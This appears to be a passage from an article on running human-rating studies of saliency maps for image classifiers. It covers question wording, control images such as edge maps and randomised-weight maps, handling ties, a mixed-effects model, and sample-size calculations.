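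How plausible a map looks may also be an unreliable sign of classifier errors. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) finds that maps changed between hospitals but did not identify the classifier's mistakes. For a convolutional network, the relation between a map's plausibility and the correctness of the label reversed from one hospital to another. The paper also notes that some networks compute the class score by averaging the cells of a class activation map. Such a map's average brightness repeats the class score, so it isn't independent evidence that the label is right.

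### A protocol for testing alignment

A researcher asking people whether a method's maps match the object should first choose one sense of alignment and write the question to fit it. To test location, the researcher could ask, "Which map's bright area better covers the boat?" To test resemblance, the researcher could show people only the map and ask them to name the object. If the question is just "Which map is better?", each person has to choose a sense, and their choices may differ.

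Every map should have the same display, and four rival pictures should appear in that display too:

| Rival | What it means if people like it as much as the real map |
|---|---|
| The photograph, drawn as a map | A copy of the picture is enough |
| An edge map | Outlines are enough, without a classifier |
| A map from the same method with random network weights | What the network learned made no visible difference |
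| A blob in the centre | A central position is enough |

If people are asked which image most resembles the object, they may well choose the photograph, since nothing looks more like the object. The saliency map could still be useful, but the result would show that the question favours copies of the object. A tie between the saliency map and the map from the randomised network would be more damaging to the saliency map.

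Comparison conditions also let researchers measure the real chance level, which may not be 50 per cent. In a 2026 study, Colin and colleagues repeated an older test in which people saw example images for a feature and chose which of two new images also activated it. When the researchers replaced the most informative examples with nearly useless ones, people still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. In the original test, people had scored 83 per cent for the ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer, but the transformer's score was further above its own chance level.

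The test should include photographs that the network misclassified, with maps drawn for the label it chose. Nguyen and colleagues set a good example by using equal numbers of right and wrong labels at three levels of difficulty. If people rate the maps of wrong labels as highly as those of right ones, a good rating can't be used to detect errors. Some photographs should also contain two labelled objects. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used such pictures and asked 200 people which class the heatmap was about. Nobody can answer that question from a heatmap that just copies the whole picture.

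Participants should be able to answer "about the same". Otherwise, people who see no difference have to guess, and a slight habit of choosing the left-hand picture could look like a preference. *ConEx* (2026) let participants choose up to three options or none. Researchers should report ties separately. If 60 answers favour one map, 40 favour the other and 100 are ties, the first map gets 60 per cent of the answers without ties, but people saw no difference in half of the comparisons.

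The program should randomise which map appears on the left, and no one should judge the same photograph twice. Each person should also see the same number of maps from each method, as in *MorphoSHAP* (2026), where each of the 43 participants saw five maps from each of four methods.

The analysis should allow for differences between people and between photographs. A common model for the probability that person $p$ prefers the new map for photograph $i$ is

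$$\log\frac{P_{pi}}{1-P_{pi}} = \beta + u_p + v_i$$

Here $\beta$ is the overall preference, $u_p$ is the person's own leaning and $v_i$ is the photograph's effect. If $\beta$ is zero, a typical person has no preference on a typical photograph. Without $v_i$ in the model, a few photographs that happen to suit one method could produce a result that doesn't hold for other photographs.

A separate group should then study the same maps and predict the classifier's outputs with the maps hidden, as in the husky and wolf experiment. Comparing the two groups would show whether the maps people like are the ones that help them make these predictions.

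### How many people and photographs

Suppose researchers want to distinguish a true preference of 60 per cent from no preference, or 50 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference. If every choice is independent, they need

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

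The normal distribution gives 1.96 for the 5 per cent risk (in either direction) and 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance.

Choices by the same person aren't independent, since someone who likes crisp pictures will tend to keep choosing them. If each person makes $m$ choices with a correlation of $\rho$, the researchers have to multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 30 choices per person and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is $1 + 29 \times 0.05 = 2.45$, so they need about 475 choices, or 16 people. With a correlation of 0.2, they need about 1,320 choices, or 44 people. A pilot study can give a rough estimate of the correlation.

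Photographs cause the same problem, because on some of them one map will look better whoever is looking. If choices about the same photograph are also correlated at 0.05, the total rises from 475 to about 516 with 100 photographs and to about 1,320 with 15. With nine photographs, no number of people would be enough, because adding people makes the estimate for those nine more precise without showing whether the preference holds for other photographs.

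Ties and multiple rival maps raise the total further. If a fifth of the answers are ties, getting 516 choices takes 645 comparisons. If the new map has to beat the edge map, the randomised map and the centre blob, and each test has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of passing all three is only about 51 per cent. Raising that to 80 per cent takes about 288 independent choices per rival instead of 194, before allowing for repeated people and photographs.
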